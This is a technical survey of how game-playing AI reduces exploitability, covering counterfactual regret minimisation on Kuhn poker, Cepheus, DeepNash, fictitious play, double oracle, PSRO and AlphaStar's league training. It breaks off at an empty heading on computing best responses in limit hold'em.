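By the fourth iteration, player 1 has stopped bluffing with the jack, but player 2 still calls with every queen. Those calls now always lose to a king, so player 2's regret for not folding starts to grow. Once player 2 calls with the queen less than a third of the time, betting the jack earns more than passing, and player 1's regret for not bluffing grows. The strategies swing back and forth from one iteration to the next, while their average settles.

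### The equilibria of Kuhn poker

The average strategy approaches a family of equilibria that a reader can check against the payoff table. Player 1 bets the jack with probability $a$ between 0 and 1/3, bets the king with probability $3a$, and never opens with a bet on the queen. After passing and facing a bet, player 1 folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen with probability $a + 1/3$. For any such $a$, player 2 can win at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, so the game is worth −1/18 to player 1.

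The factor of 3 comes from player 2's decision with the queen. When player 1 bets, player 2 knows that player 1 holds the jack or the king. Against the jack, calling wins 2 and folding loses 1, so calling is better by 3. Against the king, calling loses 2 and folding loses 1, so calling is worse by 1. If player 1 bets the jack with probability $a$ and the king with probability $b$, calling is better when $3a > b$, folding is better when $3a < b$, and the two are equally good when $b = 3a$.

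Suppose player 1 never bets the jack and always bets the king. Neither habit is a mistake by itself, because never betting the jack belongs to the equilibrium with $a = 0$ and always betting the king belongs to the one with $a = 1/3$. But when player 1 has both habits, player 2 can fold the queen to every bet. If player 1 otherwise plays as in the equilibrium with $a = 1/3$, calling with the queen two thirds of the time, a best response wins 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of 1/18, so the exploitability is 1/18. Changing how often player 1 calls with the queen would not lower it.

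Unexploitable play therefore ties together player 1's choices with different cards, much as avoiding a Dutch book ties together the prices of tickets on heads and tails. CFR's rule doesn't include this constraint, and the regrets for the jack and the king sit in separate tables. The opponent's responses link them. If player 1 bets the king too often for the number of its bluffs, player 2 learns to fold the queen, and bluffing with the jack becomes profitable.

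### The bound and the average strategy

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved how fast regret matching at every information set lowers a player's average regret:

$$R_i^T \le \frac{\Delta\, |\mathcal{I}_i| \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, $|\mathcal{I}_i|$ is the number of the player's information sets, and $|A_i|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, so the bound is about $34/\sqrt{T}$. Guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 chips would take 11.5 million iterations, and halving that bound would take four times as many.

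In practice, the method usually converges faster than the bound guarantees. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on limit hold'em, the form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, after grouping similar hands to shrink the game to $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ positions. Their program dealt random cards in each iteration and updated only the 6,378 information sets that those cards made possible. After 200 million iterations, an opponent restricted to the same simplified game could win less than 13 mbb/g, and after 2 billion, only 2.2. Ten times as many iterations cut exploitability to about a sixth, while the bound, which shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, would fall only to about a third. These figures are not upper limits on what an opponent could win in the full game.

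The average strategy needs some care. It is a mixture of whole strategies, as if the player picked one of the $T$ iterations at random before each hand and followed that iteration's strategy to the end. At a particular information set, the iterations that lead the player there more often should count for more:

$$\bar\sigma^T(I, a) = \frac{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)\, \sigma^t(I, a)}{\sum_t \pi_i^t(I)}$$

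The weight $\pi_i^t(I)$ is the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching $I$. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 passes with the queen half the time and then calls a bet half the time. In the second, it would always call after passing, but it never passes with the queen. The second iteration therefore has a weight of zero, and the average probability of calling is still 1/2.

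The proof that CFR converges to equilibrium covers only the average strategy. According to Neller and Lanctot, the most common misunderstanding of CFR is that the final strategy also converges. In the table above, the latest strategy goes from always betting the jack to never betting it within two iterations.

### Positions that training never corrects

CFR uses two different weights, and the difference determines which mistakes it corrects. It weights the average strategy by the player's own probability of reaching an information set, and the regrets only by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there.

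As a result, a player keeps learning at positions it avoids. In the second iteration of Kuhn poker, player 1 bets every card, so it never faces a bet after passing. But player 2 would bet if player 1 passed, so player 1's regrets for calling and folding at that position still change. This is useful because a player can only tell whether an avoided move is bad if it knows how to play well after making it.

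A position that the opponent never leads to has a weight of zero, and its regrets stop changing. Also in the second iteration, player 2 learns nothing about how to play after a pass, because player 1 never passes. Here the gap is temporary, since player 1 passes again in the third iteration. (A weight that is small but steady does no harm, because regret matching depends only on the proportions between the regrets.)

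The gap can also be permanent. Suppose player 1 may throw away three chips before the deal, after which the two play Kuhn poker as usual. In the first iteration player 1 does this half the time, and player 2 updates its regrets for the hands that follow. The loss is so large that player 1 never does it again, so player 2's strategy for those hands stays as the first update left it. It bets every card after a pass, folds the jack to a bet, and calls with the queen and the king. As training continues, this strategy makes up a growing share of player 2's average for those hands.

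Player 2 plays Kuhn poker badly here. Player 1 could pass with every card, then fold the jack and call with the queen or king, winning 1/3 of a chip per hand. With optimal play on both sides, player 1 would lose 1/18 of a chip per hand. But player 1 must first pay three chips to get this chance, so no opponent gains by taking it. Player 2's exploitability is therefore still zero, even though its play there gives up 7/18 of a chip per hand compared with optimal play.

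Exploitability therefore does not penalise errors that cost less than the opponent's own mistake in getting there.

### Cepheus

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that two-player limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved". Weakly solving a game means finding a strategy that secures the game's value from the opening position, even if it plays badly at positions that only an opponent's error can produce. Their program, Cepheus, played the full game without grouping hands. Zinkevich and colleagues had counted about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets in that game.

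Cepheus used a variant called CFR+. According to *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), CFR+ resets negative regret totals to zero after every iteration, gives later iterations more weight in the average, and updates the two players in turn instead of together. After four iterations of ordinary CFR, the total regret for betting the jack is −5/12, and betting would have to make up that whole deficit before player 1 tried it again. With the reset, the total would start from zero, and player 1 could resume bluffing as soon as betting became the better choice.

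CFR+ has the same theoretical rate of convergence as CFR but needs much less computation in practice. Computing a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em still took 4,800 processors 68 days, and compression reduced the tables from 262 tebibytes to 10.9. The resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g, compared with 750 for a player who always folds.

Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that a player who is better by 10 mbb/g needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the edge, so an edge as small as 1 mbb/g would take over 100 million. At 200 hands an hour for twelve hours a day, that is more than a century of play, even for an opponent who already knew the best response.

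### Replacing the tables with neural networks

Cepheus stored numbers for every information set, which is impossible in larger games. Researchers instead train neural networks to estimate the regrets, so that a program can generalise to positions it has never visited, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Weighting by reach causes trouble in long games, where the probability that an opponent's play leads to a particular position can be tiny and differs enormously between positions. A network then has to learn targets on very different scales. Xu and colleagues remove the weight and train the network on advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the current mixture once the player is at the position. They also add discounting and the resets of CFR+.

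Their method still learns little about positions that opponents avoid. It samples one line of play at a time, and only the learning player makes random exploratory moves. The opponent follows its current strategy, so the data never include actions the opponent doesn't take.

Xu and colleagues measured exploitability in eight small games, and their two algorithms converged faster than earlier neural methods in most of them. In flop hold'em, a larger poker game, they instead tested the algorithms in 20,000 matches against five rule-based programs. The new algorithms won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while two earlier neural versions of CFR lost 2.0 and 7.8. These results show that the new algorithms beat five particular styles of play, but not how much a trained exploiter would win against them.

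In small games, tables are still far more precise than neural networks. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (El Jaafari, 2025), a single-author preprint, reports that its best neural configuration reached an exploitability of 0.0628 in Kuhn poker, down from 0.156 for the standard version. If the unit is chips, that is more than the 1/18, or 0.056, that player 1 gives up by never bluffing with the jack while always betting the king. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game with 936 information sets, the best figure was 0.2386, while *StratFormer* reports an exploitability below $10^{-6}$ there from CFR with tables.

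A neural network can also do only part of the calculation. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) runs CFR on the section of the game near the current position and uses a trained network to estimate the counterfactual values where that section ends.

### Self-play that settles down by itself

Averaging is difficult with neural networks because a program has to either store every past network, which takes a lot of memory, or train another one to imitate their average, which is inexact. Neither would be needed if the latest strategy converged. It does not converge in games like rock-paper-scissors under ordinary self-play, in which an agent keeps improving against a copy of itself. An agent that plays too much rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again.

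Regularisation stops the cycle by penalising a player for moving away from a reference strategy. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The game has about $10^{535}$ possible states. The paper's program, DeepNash, repeats three steps.

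It starts by changing the payoffs. Each time a player takes an action $a$, it pays the opponent a charge of

$$c(a) = \eta\,\big[\ln \pi(a) - \ln \rho(a)\big]$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the player's current strategy gives to the action, $\rho(a)$ is the probability that its reference strategy gives to it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the charge. The charge is positive for an action the player chooses more often than the reference does and negative for one it chooses less often. Whatever one player pays, the other receives, so the game remains zero-sum. Next, the players learn by raising the probability of actions that do better than average in the changed game. With the charge in place, this process converges to a single point instead of cycling. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, so DeepNash makes it the new reference strategy and starts again.

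Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies and $\eta = 0.2$. Both players start with a reference strategy of showing heads 99.9% of the time. After the first cycle, the player who wants a match shows heads 89.6% of the time, and the other shows heads 26.3% of the time. Repeating the calculation from there gives about 47% and 39%, and then 48% and 50%. The players' latest strategies approach the equilibrium of equal odds without any averaging.

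The convergence proof assumes exact learning steps, whereas DeepNash approximates them with a neural network. The network also gives every legal move some probability, including blunders, so DeepNash's designers removed very unlikely moves during the last part of training and again during play.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the Gravon website and at least 97% of its games against each of eight other programs. Perolat and colleagues describe its strategy as an approximate equilibrium, but they did not measure its exploitability because finding a best response in Stratego is computationally intractable. The matches are weaker evidence than such a measurement, because human opponents had little time to search for a weakness in fifty games. Although the algorithm does not need an exploiter, Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former world champion, looked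 for weaknesses in successive versions during development, and the team used what he found to improve the program.

### How well simpler methods do

Exploitability can be measured exactly in smaller games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote fast programs to do this for five games with roughly 6 to 27 million information sets each. The games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

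They tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods could match algorithms designed for such games. A policy-gradient method adjusts a strategy directly toward actions that earn more. One recent example, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next strategy at each step by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}\, q(A) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

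The first term is the expected payoff, where $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term keeps the strategy near a reference $\rho$, and the third keeps each step small. Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO, a standard algorithm for single-agent tasks, also does all three. Its usual bonus for randomness works much like the second term with a $\rho$ that gives every action the same probability.

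Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods reached the lowest exploitability overall. A neural version of CFR and the algorithms that train best responses did worse, and the algorithm behind DeepNash usually did too. Earlier studies may have found PPO weak because it needs a larger randomness bonus in these games than in single-agent tasks.

Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have proven their hypothesis. Four of the five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each competing family, and they stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. They also tuned the competing algorithms themselves. Even so, the results undercut the common view that self-play needs explicit best responses or CFR to produce strategies that are hard to exploit.

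Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that a policy-gradient method in self-play comes close to an equilibrium of the regularised game. Their guarantee is for the best strategy reached during training, which may not be the latest one, and the regularised game's equilibrium only approximates the original game's.

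*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, June 2026) applies plain policy-gradient self-play to a much larger game, a real-time strategy game in which the agent was rewarded only for wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a public ladder. The version that played best used a moving average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones, but averaging parameters is not the same as averaging strategies and has none of CFR's guarantees. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so they still won 26% and 36% of their games. These win rates don't measure how often an opponent trained specifically against the agent would win.

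## Training against explicit exploiters, from fictitious play to leagues

CFR and DeepNash reach hard-to-exploit strategies without computing a best response. An older line of methods computes a best response, or trains a network to approximate one, and then uses it as an opponent. One exploiter is rarely enough, because an agent can learn to beat the newest exploiter while forgetting how to beat an earlier one. These methods therefore differ mostly in which opponents they keep and how often the agent plays each one.

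### Why plain self-play can cycle

In rock-paper-scissors, plain self-play moves an agent from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If the agent switches fully to the best response each time, every version beats the one before it but still has an exploitability of 1.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Suppose the agent plays the gestures with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, and keeps adjusting each probability in proportion to what that gesture earns against its own copy. Rock earns $s-p$, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. Multiplying each payoff by the distance of that gesture's probability from 1/3 and adding the results gives

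$$(r-\tfrac13)(s-p) + (p-\tfrac13)(r-s) + (s-\tfrac13)(p-r) = 0$$

whatever the probabilities are. Each step is therefore at a right angle to the line between the current strategy and equal thirds. The strategy circles the equilibrium, and because each step is straight, it ends up slightly farther out. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 1.5% per step until the agent stops using one of the gestures.

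Agents can also specialise in the opponent they trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents in laser tag, a small grid world in which agents score by tagging each other with a light beam. They repeated the training with different random seeds and paired agents from different runs. These pairs scored 34% fewer points in total than pairs that had trained together on the smallest map, and 72% fewer on the largest.

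### Fictitious play

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) credits fictitious play to George Brown in 1951. In each round, each player finds a best response to the opponent's average play so far, then adds that response to their own average.

Suppose both players start with rock and keep their last gesture when two are equally good.

| Rounds played | Latest run | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
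|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, once | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | paper, 3 times | 1, 3, 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | scissors, 6 times | 1, 3, 6 | 3/10 |
| 19 | rock, 9 times | 10, 3, 6 | 4/19 |
| 31 | paper, 12 times | 10, 15, 6 | 5/31 |

Each run of the same move is three rounds longer than the last. After 976 rounds, the exploitability of the average strategy is about 0.027, even though both players have played paper in each of the last 75 rounds. In this example, halving the exploitability takes roughly four times as many rounds.

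In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy in fictitious play always approaches a Nash equilibrium. As with CFR, this guarantee covers only the average strategy. Lanctot and colleagues note that fictitious play can tolerate approximate best responses. Neural fictitious self-play trains a second network to imitate the average strategy, using a store of 2 million past decisions.

Fictitious play also wastes effort. Between rounds 902 and 976, the players compute the same best response 75 times.

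### Double oracle

Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, computes each best response once and then works out how to mix the responses. Each player keeps a list of strategies. In each round, the algorithm solves the small game in which players may use only the strategies on their lists. It then finds each player's best response to that solution among all the strategies in the full game and adds it to that player's list.

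Rock-paper-scissors takes three rounds if both lists start with only rock:

| Strategies on each list | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| rock, paper, scissors | equal thirds | nothing does better | 0 |

The last row also shows when to stop. If no strategy in the full game does better against the mixture than the strategies already on the list, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. A finite game has only finitely many pure strategies to add, so the process must end.

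In the worst case, it has to list every strategy first, as it does here. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games the equilibrium mixes fewer strategies as play gets longer, which makes this less of a concern.

Exploitability can also rise along the way. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth gesture that loses a quarter of a point to each of the other three and ties with itself, and both lists start with only that gesture. Always playing it has an exploitability of 1/4. Rock is a best response, and once both lists include it, always playing rock is the equilibrium of the small game. Exploitability rises to 1 and stays there until both paper and scissors are on the lists. A designer who stopped after the first best response would therefore have a more exploitable strategy than at the start.

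### PSRO: double oracle with learned responses

In large games, nobody can list all the strategies or compute an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) instead keep a list of trained neural networks and estimate the payoffs between them by having them play each other. PSRO then uses reinforcement learning to train a new network to approximate a best response to opponents drawn from a mixture of the saved networks, adds it to the list, and repeats. Since the opponents stay fixed while the new network trains, any single-agent learning algorithm can train it.

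Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the mixture:

| Opponents of the network in training | Method |
|---|---|
| only its own current copy | plain self-play |
| only the latest saved network | iterated best response |
| all saved networks, equally often | fictitious play |
| the equilibrium of the game among saved networks | double oracle |

Lanctot and colleagues preferred a compromise in which every saved network keeps some minimum probability. A new network trained only against an equilibrium learns nothing about positions that the equilibrium never reaches. Similarly, in the second row of the double-oracle example, the new strategy never plays against rock.

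According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games as long as each player keeps adding new strategies. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out that the reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and may not find a good best response, especially in complex tasks. This weakens double oracle's stopping rule, because when a new network cannot beat the mixture, that result alone doesn't show whether the mixture is hard to exploit or the training failed. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees no longer hold beyond two-player zero-sum games.

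With $K$ saved networks for each of $n$ players, the payoff table has $K^n$ entries, and the program has to estimate each one by simulating games. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulations as the main use of computation and tries to remove them, while *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of play that training needs.

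Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel version that uses fewer computing resources. It trains a fixed number of levels at once, with each level learning against those below it. In laser tag, the share of reward that agents lost when paired with an agent from another training run fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest.

In Leduc poker, both PSRO and the parallel version reduced exploitability faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off at a higher value. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable because it learns a mixture of actions at every position, while PSRO picks a whole strategy at the start of a hand. But PSRO won more from fixed opponents, probably because its networks were trained to exploit other strategies.

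### Exploitability descent

Fictitious play and PSRO give guarantees for a mixture of strategies. Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, proposed a method whose guarantee covers the strategy in training. In each iteration, the algorithm computes an exact best response to the current strategy and then moves the strategy a small step toward the actions that earn more against that response:

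$$\pi^t = \Pi\big(\pi^{t-1} + \alpha^t\, q^b\big)$$

Here $q^b$ gives each action's payoff against the best response $b$, $\alpha^t$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ maps the result to the nearest probability distribution.

The table follows the rock-heavy player with steps of 0.05.

| Step | Rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | paper | 0.25 |
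| 1 | 0.45, 0.25, 0.30 | paper | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 | rock | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | paper | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | rock | 0.05 |

The best response changes to rock after the second step, so the player doesn't drift all the way to scissors as it would against an opponent who always plays paper.

Self-play steps run at a right angle to the direction of equal thirds, whereas these steps point partly toward it. If the exploitability is $e$ and the step size is $\alpha$, each step changes the squared distance from equal thirds by $-2\alpha(e-\alpha)$, so the strategy gets closer whenever its exploitability exceeds the step size. With steps of 0.05, it stops improving at an exploitability of 0.05 and circles there, so the steps have to shrink over time.

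Lockhart and colleagues prove that with strategies stored in tables, step sizes that shrink suitably, and the counterfactual values used in CFR, training produces strategies as close to optimal as desired. The best strategy need not be the latest, but it is easy to identify because the algorithm already computes a best response to each one. The proof builds on CFR-BR, an earlier method that runs CFR against a best response.

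An ordinary action value averages over the positions in an information set, which requires dividing by the probability that the opponent's play leads to them. A best response often avoids those positions entirely, which makes the probability zero and leaves the regret bound undefined. Counterfactual values avoid this division. Lockhart and colleagues had to correct their original theorem for ordinary values, and the corrected version does not guarantee convergence.

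In tests on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and Goofspiel (a bidding card game), exploitability descent with tables converged about as fast as CFR and fictitious play. With neural networks, it was more erratic but reached lower exploitability in two of the games than any of the table methods in the same number of iterations. In Leduc poker, the neural version reached an exploitability of 0.08 after about 100,000 iterations, while neural fictitious self-play took about a million. These results are not directly comparable, because exploitability descent used exact best responses and neural fictitious self-play learned approximate ones from samples.

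Relying on an exact best response also limits the method. The experiments evaluated the strategy at every position in every iteration, which is feasible only in small games, and the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. In Rudolph and colleagues' tests on larger games, algorithms that train best responses did worse than plain policy-gradient methods.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is too large for any of these guarantees to apply. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings, mostly without seeing what the other is doing. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units. An agent has about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions.

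*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, an agent that reached the highest league of human players. Its networks first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. They were then trained by reinforcement learning to win, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation-trained network. The main agents were also sometimes rewarded for following the opening and army of a randomly chosen human game. Without this human data, an agent would be very unlikely to discover, say, how to build and use aircraft, because clumsy attempts at this lose more games than a practised ground attack.

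The agents trained in a league, a growing population of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. The league had three kinds of agent, which differed in which opponents they faced, when the league saved a copy of them, and whether they then restarted from the imitation-trained network.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | When the league saves a copy | Reset after saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
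| main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all saved players; 15% main players it has forgotten how to beat and old main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | never |
| main exploiter | 3 | current main agents | when it beats all three in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | always |
| league exploiter | 6 | all saved players | when it beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

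Only the main agents were meant for use after training. A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in them, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that no saved player can beat. Neither kind of exploiter needs to be robust, and the resets encourage a variety of attacks. If the 15% category is empty, the main agent uses those games for more self-play. A main exploiter that wins fewer than 20% of its games also plays saved copies of the main agents, to have opponents near its own level.

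Playing all past opponents equally often, as in fictitious play, would waste games on those the agent already beats. The league instead chooses a saved opponent with a probability proportional to

$$f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's current chance of beating that opponent, and a larger $p$ concentrates play on the hardest ones. With $p = 2$ and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An opponent that it always beats gets no games at all, but the league keeps updating its estimates, so that opponent returns if the agent starts losing to it.

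The weighting also affects what training rewards. An agent that always beats 99 saved players and always loses to the hundredth has an average win rate of 99%. If it plays all 100 equally often, fixing the weakness earns little extra reward, whereas the weighted scheme makes the hundredth player its only opponent. Vinyals and colleagues describe the weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average.

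Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues note that fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but they do not prove that their league does.

### What the exploiters contributed

To measure the effect of each part, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents in shorter runs with one race on one map. They rated the main agents by Elo, which estimates strength from wins and losses against a set of test opponents. They also measured relative population performance, the expected result between two leagues when each plays its best mixture of agents.

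| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| with main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| with main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so the test may favour a league that trained with similar agents. The population measure is narrower than exploitability because it covers only opponents that some league has produced.

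Another comparison, without exploiters, tested different ways of choosing opponents. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, but its win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%. Playing all past versions equally often raised that win rate to 69% but lowered the Elo to 1,143. An even mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents did best on both measures, with an Elo of 1,540 and a win rate of 71%.

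In the full run, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the Protoss players that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The main agents also improved against 17 agents that the researchers had trained separately to follow particular human strategies.

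The main exploiters became less successful during training. Vinyals and colleagues take this and the results against the 17 agents as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But after each reset, a main exploiter has to start again from the imitation-trained network, and its target is stronger every time. Its success could have fallen because the main agents had fewer weaknesses, or because it no longer had enough time to find them.

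AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues state that this evaluation doesn't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it under repeated play. The matchmaking system chose the opponents, and the final version played only 30 games with each race, so people had little chance to study it. The researchers cut short an earlier test because players had begun to recognise the agent.

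### Weaknesses the league missed

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies in the released Battle.net games. One was the cannon rush, in which a player secretly builds gun towers next to the opponent's base early in the game. Vinyals and colleagues had listed a cannon rush as an example of the strategies their 17 test agents followed, so the weakness survived even though they knew about the strategy. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to AlphaStar rarely sending units to scout what its opponent was building.

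Earlier, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had tried to reproduce the league in *TStarBot-X* with much less compute, using one race and one map. When they used AlphaStar's types of agent, the whole league settled on a few kinds of unit within five days. Training periods as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days each, but shorter ones left the exploiters too weak to catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened over time.

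Han and colleagues replaced the league exploiters with three new kinds. One starts from a network that imitates a particular human strategy. Another continues training the past exploiter that does best against the main agent. The third continues from a past exploiter that the main agent can beat but that still wins 20% to 50% of their games. The league's strategies became more varied, and after 33 days the main agent won nine of ten games against two players in Master, the rank below Grandmaster.

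One effective exploiter caused a different problem. For a while, it blocked the entrance to its own base and then attacked with aircraft. The main agent learned to build anti-aircraft defences whenever an opponent blocked its entrance, before seeing any aircraft. Like the rock player who ends up playing only scissors against a paper player, it had adapted to one opponent, and the defences would waste resources against anyone who blocked the entrance for another reason.

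### Giving the exploiters a direction

Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star, a successor to AlphaStar, to address its weak exploiters and poor scouting. When they reimplemented AlphaStar, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, apparently because searching the whole game freely from the same starting point had become too hard.

They therefore had 80% of the exploiters each follow one of 193 human openings until its next reset. Some start as a copy of the current main agent and practise one of the openings with which it wins most, to find flaws in how the main agent handles details of play. Others start from the imitation-trained network and practise an opening that the main agent follows badly, to find whole strategies that it has neglected.

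Rare openings are hard to learn even when an agent is given one as a goal. AlphaStar's reward for resembling an opening lets an agent earn reward by building the common units while skipping the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item only up to the first mistake, and trained the agent directly on the item it had got wrong. On six rare openings, exploiters trained this way built the last item correctly 50% to 80% of the time when everything before it was right, while those trained with AlphaStar's reward never did. An unguided exploiter's failure to beat an agent with a rare opening is therefore weak evidence that the opening doesn't work.

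ROA-Star's agents also have a network that predicts what the opponent is building out of sight, and they earn a reward when scouting improves its predictions. After five days of training, Huang and colleagues compared each version's win rate against whichever other version was hardest for it. The AlphaStar reimplementation won 6% of these games. Adding only directed exploiters raised this to 21%, adding only the prediction network and scouting reward raised it to 19%, and adding both raised it to 50%. The exploiters therefore helped more when the agent also had better information about its opponent.

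After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every saved player in the two leagues. ROA-Star won 84% of its games on average and 44% against its hardest opponent, compared with 70% and 1% for the AlphaStar reimplementation. The comparison used one race and one map, with far less computation than the original AlphaStar, so it tests the training methods rather than the agent that played on Battle.net.

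Huang and colleagues then tested whether human players could exploit ROA-Star over repeated games. Three professionals each played 20 games, in two sessions a week apart, against ROA-Star, which had trained for 50 days. They could watch recordings between games, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players found no strategy that could beat it continually. But 20 games per player is a small sample. ROA-Star also led all three players at first, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it, so it must have lost more of the later games than it won in the two drawn series.

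## Measuring how much the best opponent can win

A match such as ROA-Star's series against professionals can put a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, but not an upper bound. Suppose two players swap seats so that neither has an advantage, and one wins an average of $x$ per game. The loser's exploitability is then at least $x$, because the best possible opponent would win at least as much. An opponent that researchers design or train to attack the agent also gives only a lower bound, so if it fails, a better one might still succeed. Finding the exact value requires computing an exact best response to the agent's whole strategy.

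### Computing an exact best response

For example, suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker chooses between its two actions with equal probability at every decision. At each of its six information sets, player 2 weights its payoff against each card player 1 might hold by the probability that the deal and player 1's strategy lead there, then picks the action with the higher total.

| Player 2's card | Player 1's move | Best reply | Contribution to player 2's average payoff |
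|---|---|---|---|
| jack | pass | bet | −1/12 |
| jack | bet | fold | −1/6 |
| queen | pass | bet | 1/12 |
| queen | bet | call | 0 |
| king | pass | bet | 1/4 |
| king | bet | call | 1/3 |

When player 2 has the queen and faces a bet, player 1 holds the jack or the king, and each case has probability 1/12. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so it contributes 0. Folding loses 1 in both cases and contributes −1/6, so player 2 calls. The six contributions add up to 5/12. An optimal player 1 loses 1/18 per hand, so the exploitability of the random strategy is 5/12 − 1/18 = 13/36, or about 0.36 chips.

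Player 2 has to choose one reply for each information set. If it could see player 1's card, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, and this line of the table would contribute 1/12 instead of 0. A calculation that allowed this would overstate exploitability, since no legal strategy can do it.

In games where the responder makes several decisions, the calculation works backwards from the end of the game, so the value of the best play after each action is known before the actions are compared.

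### Limit hold'em in a day

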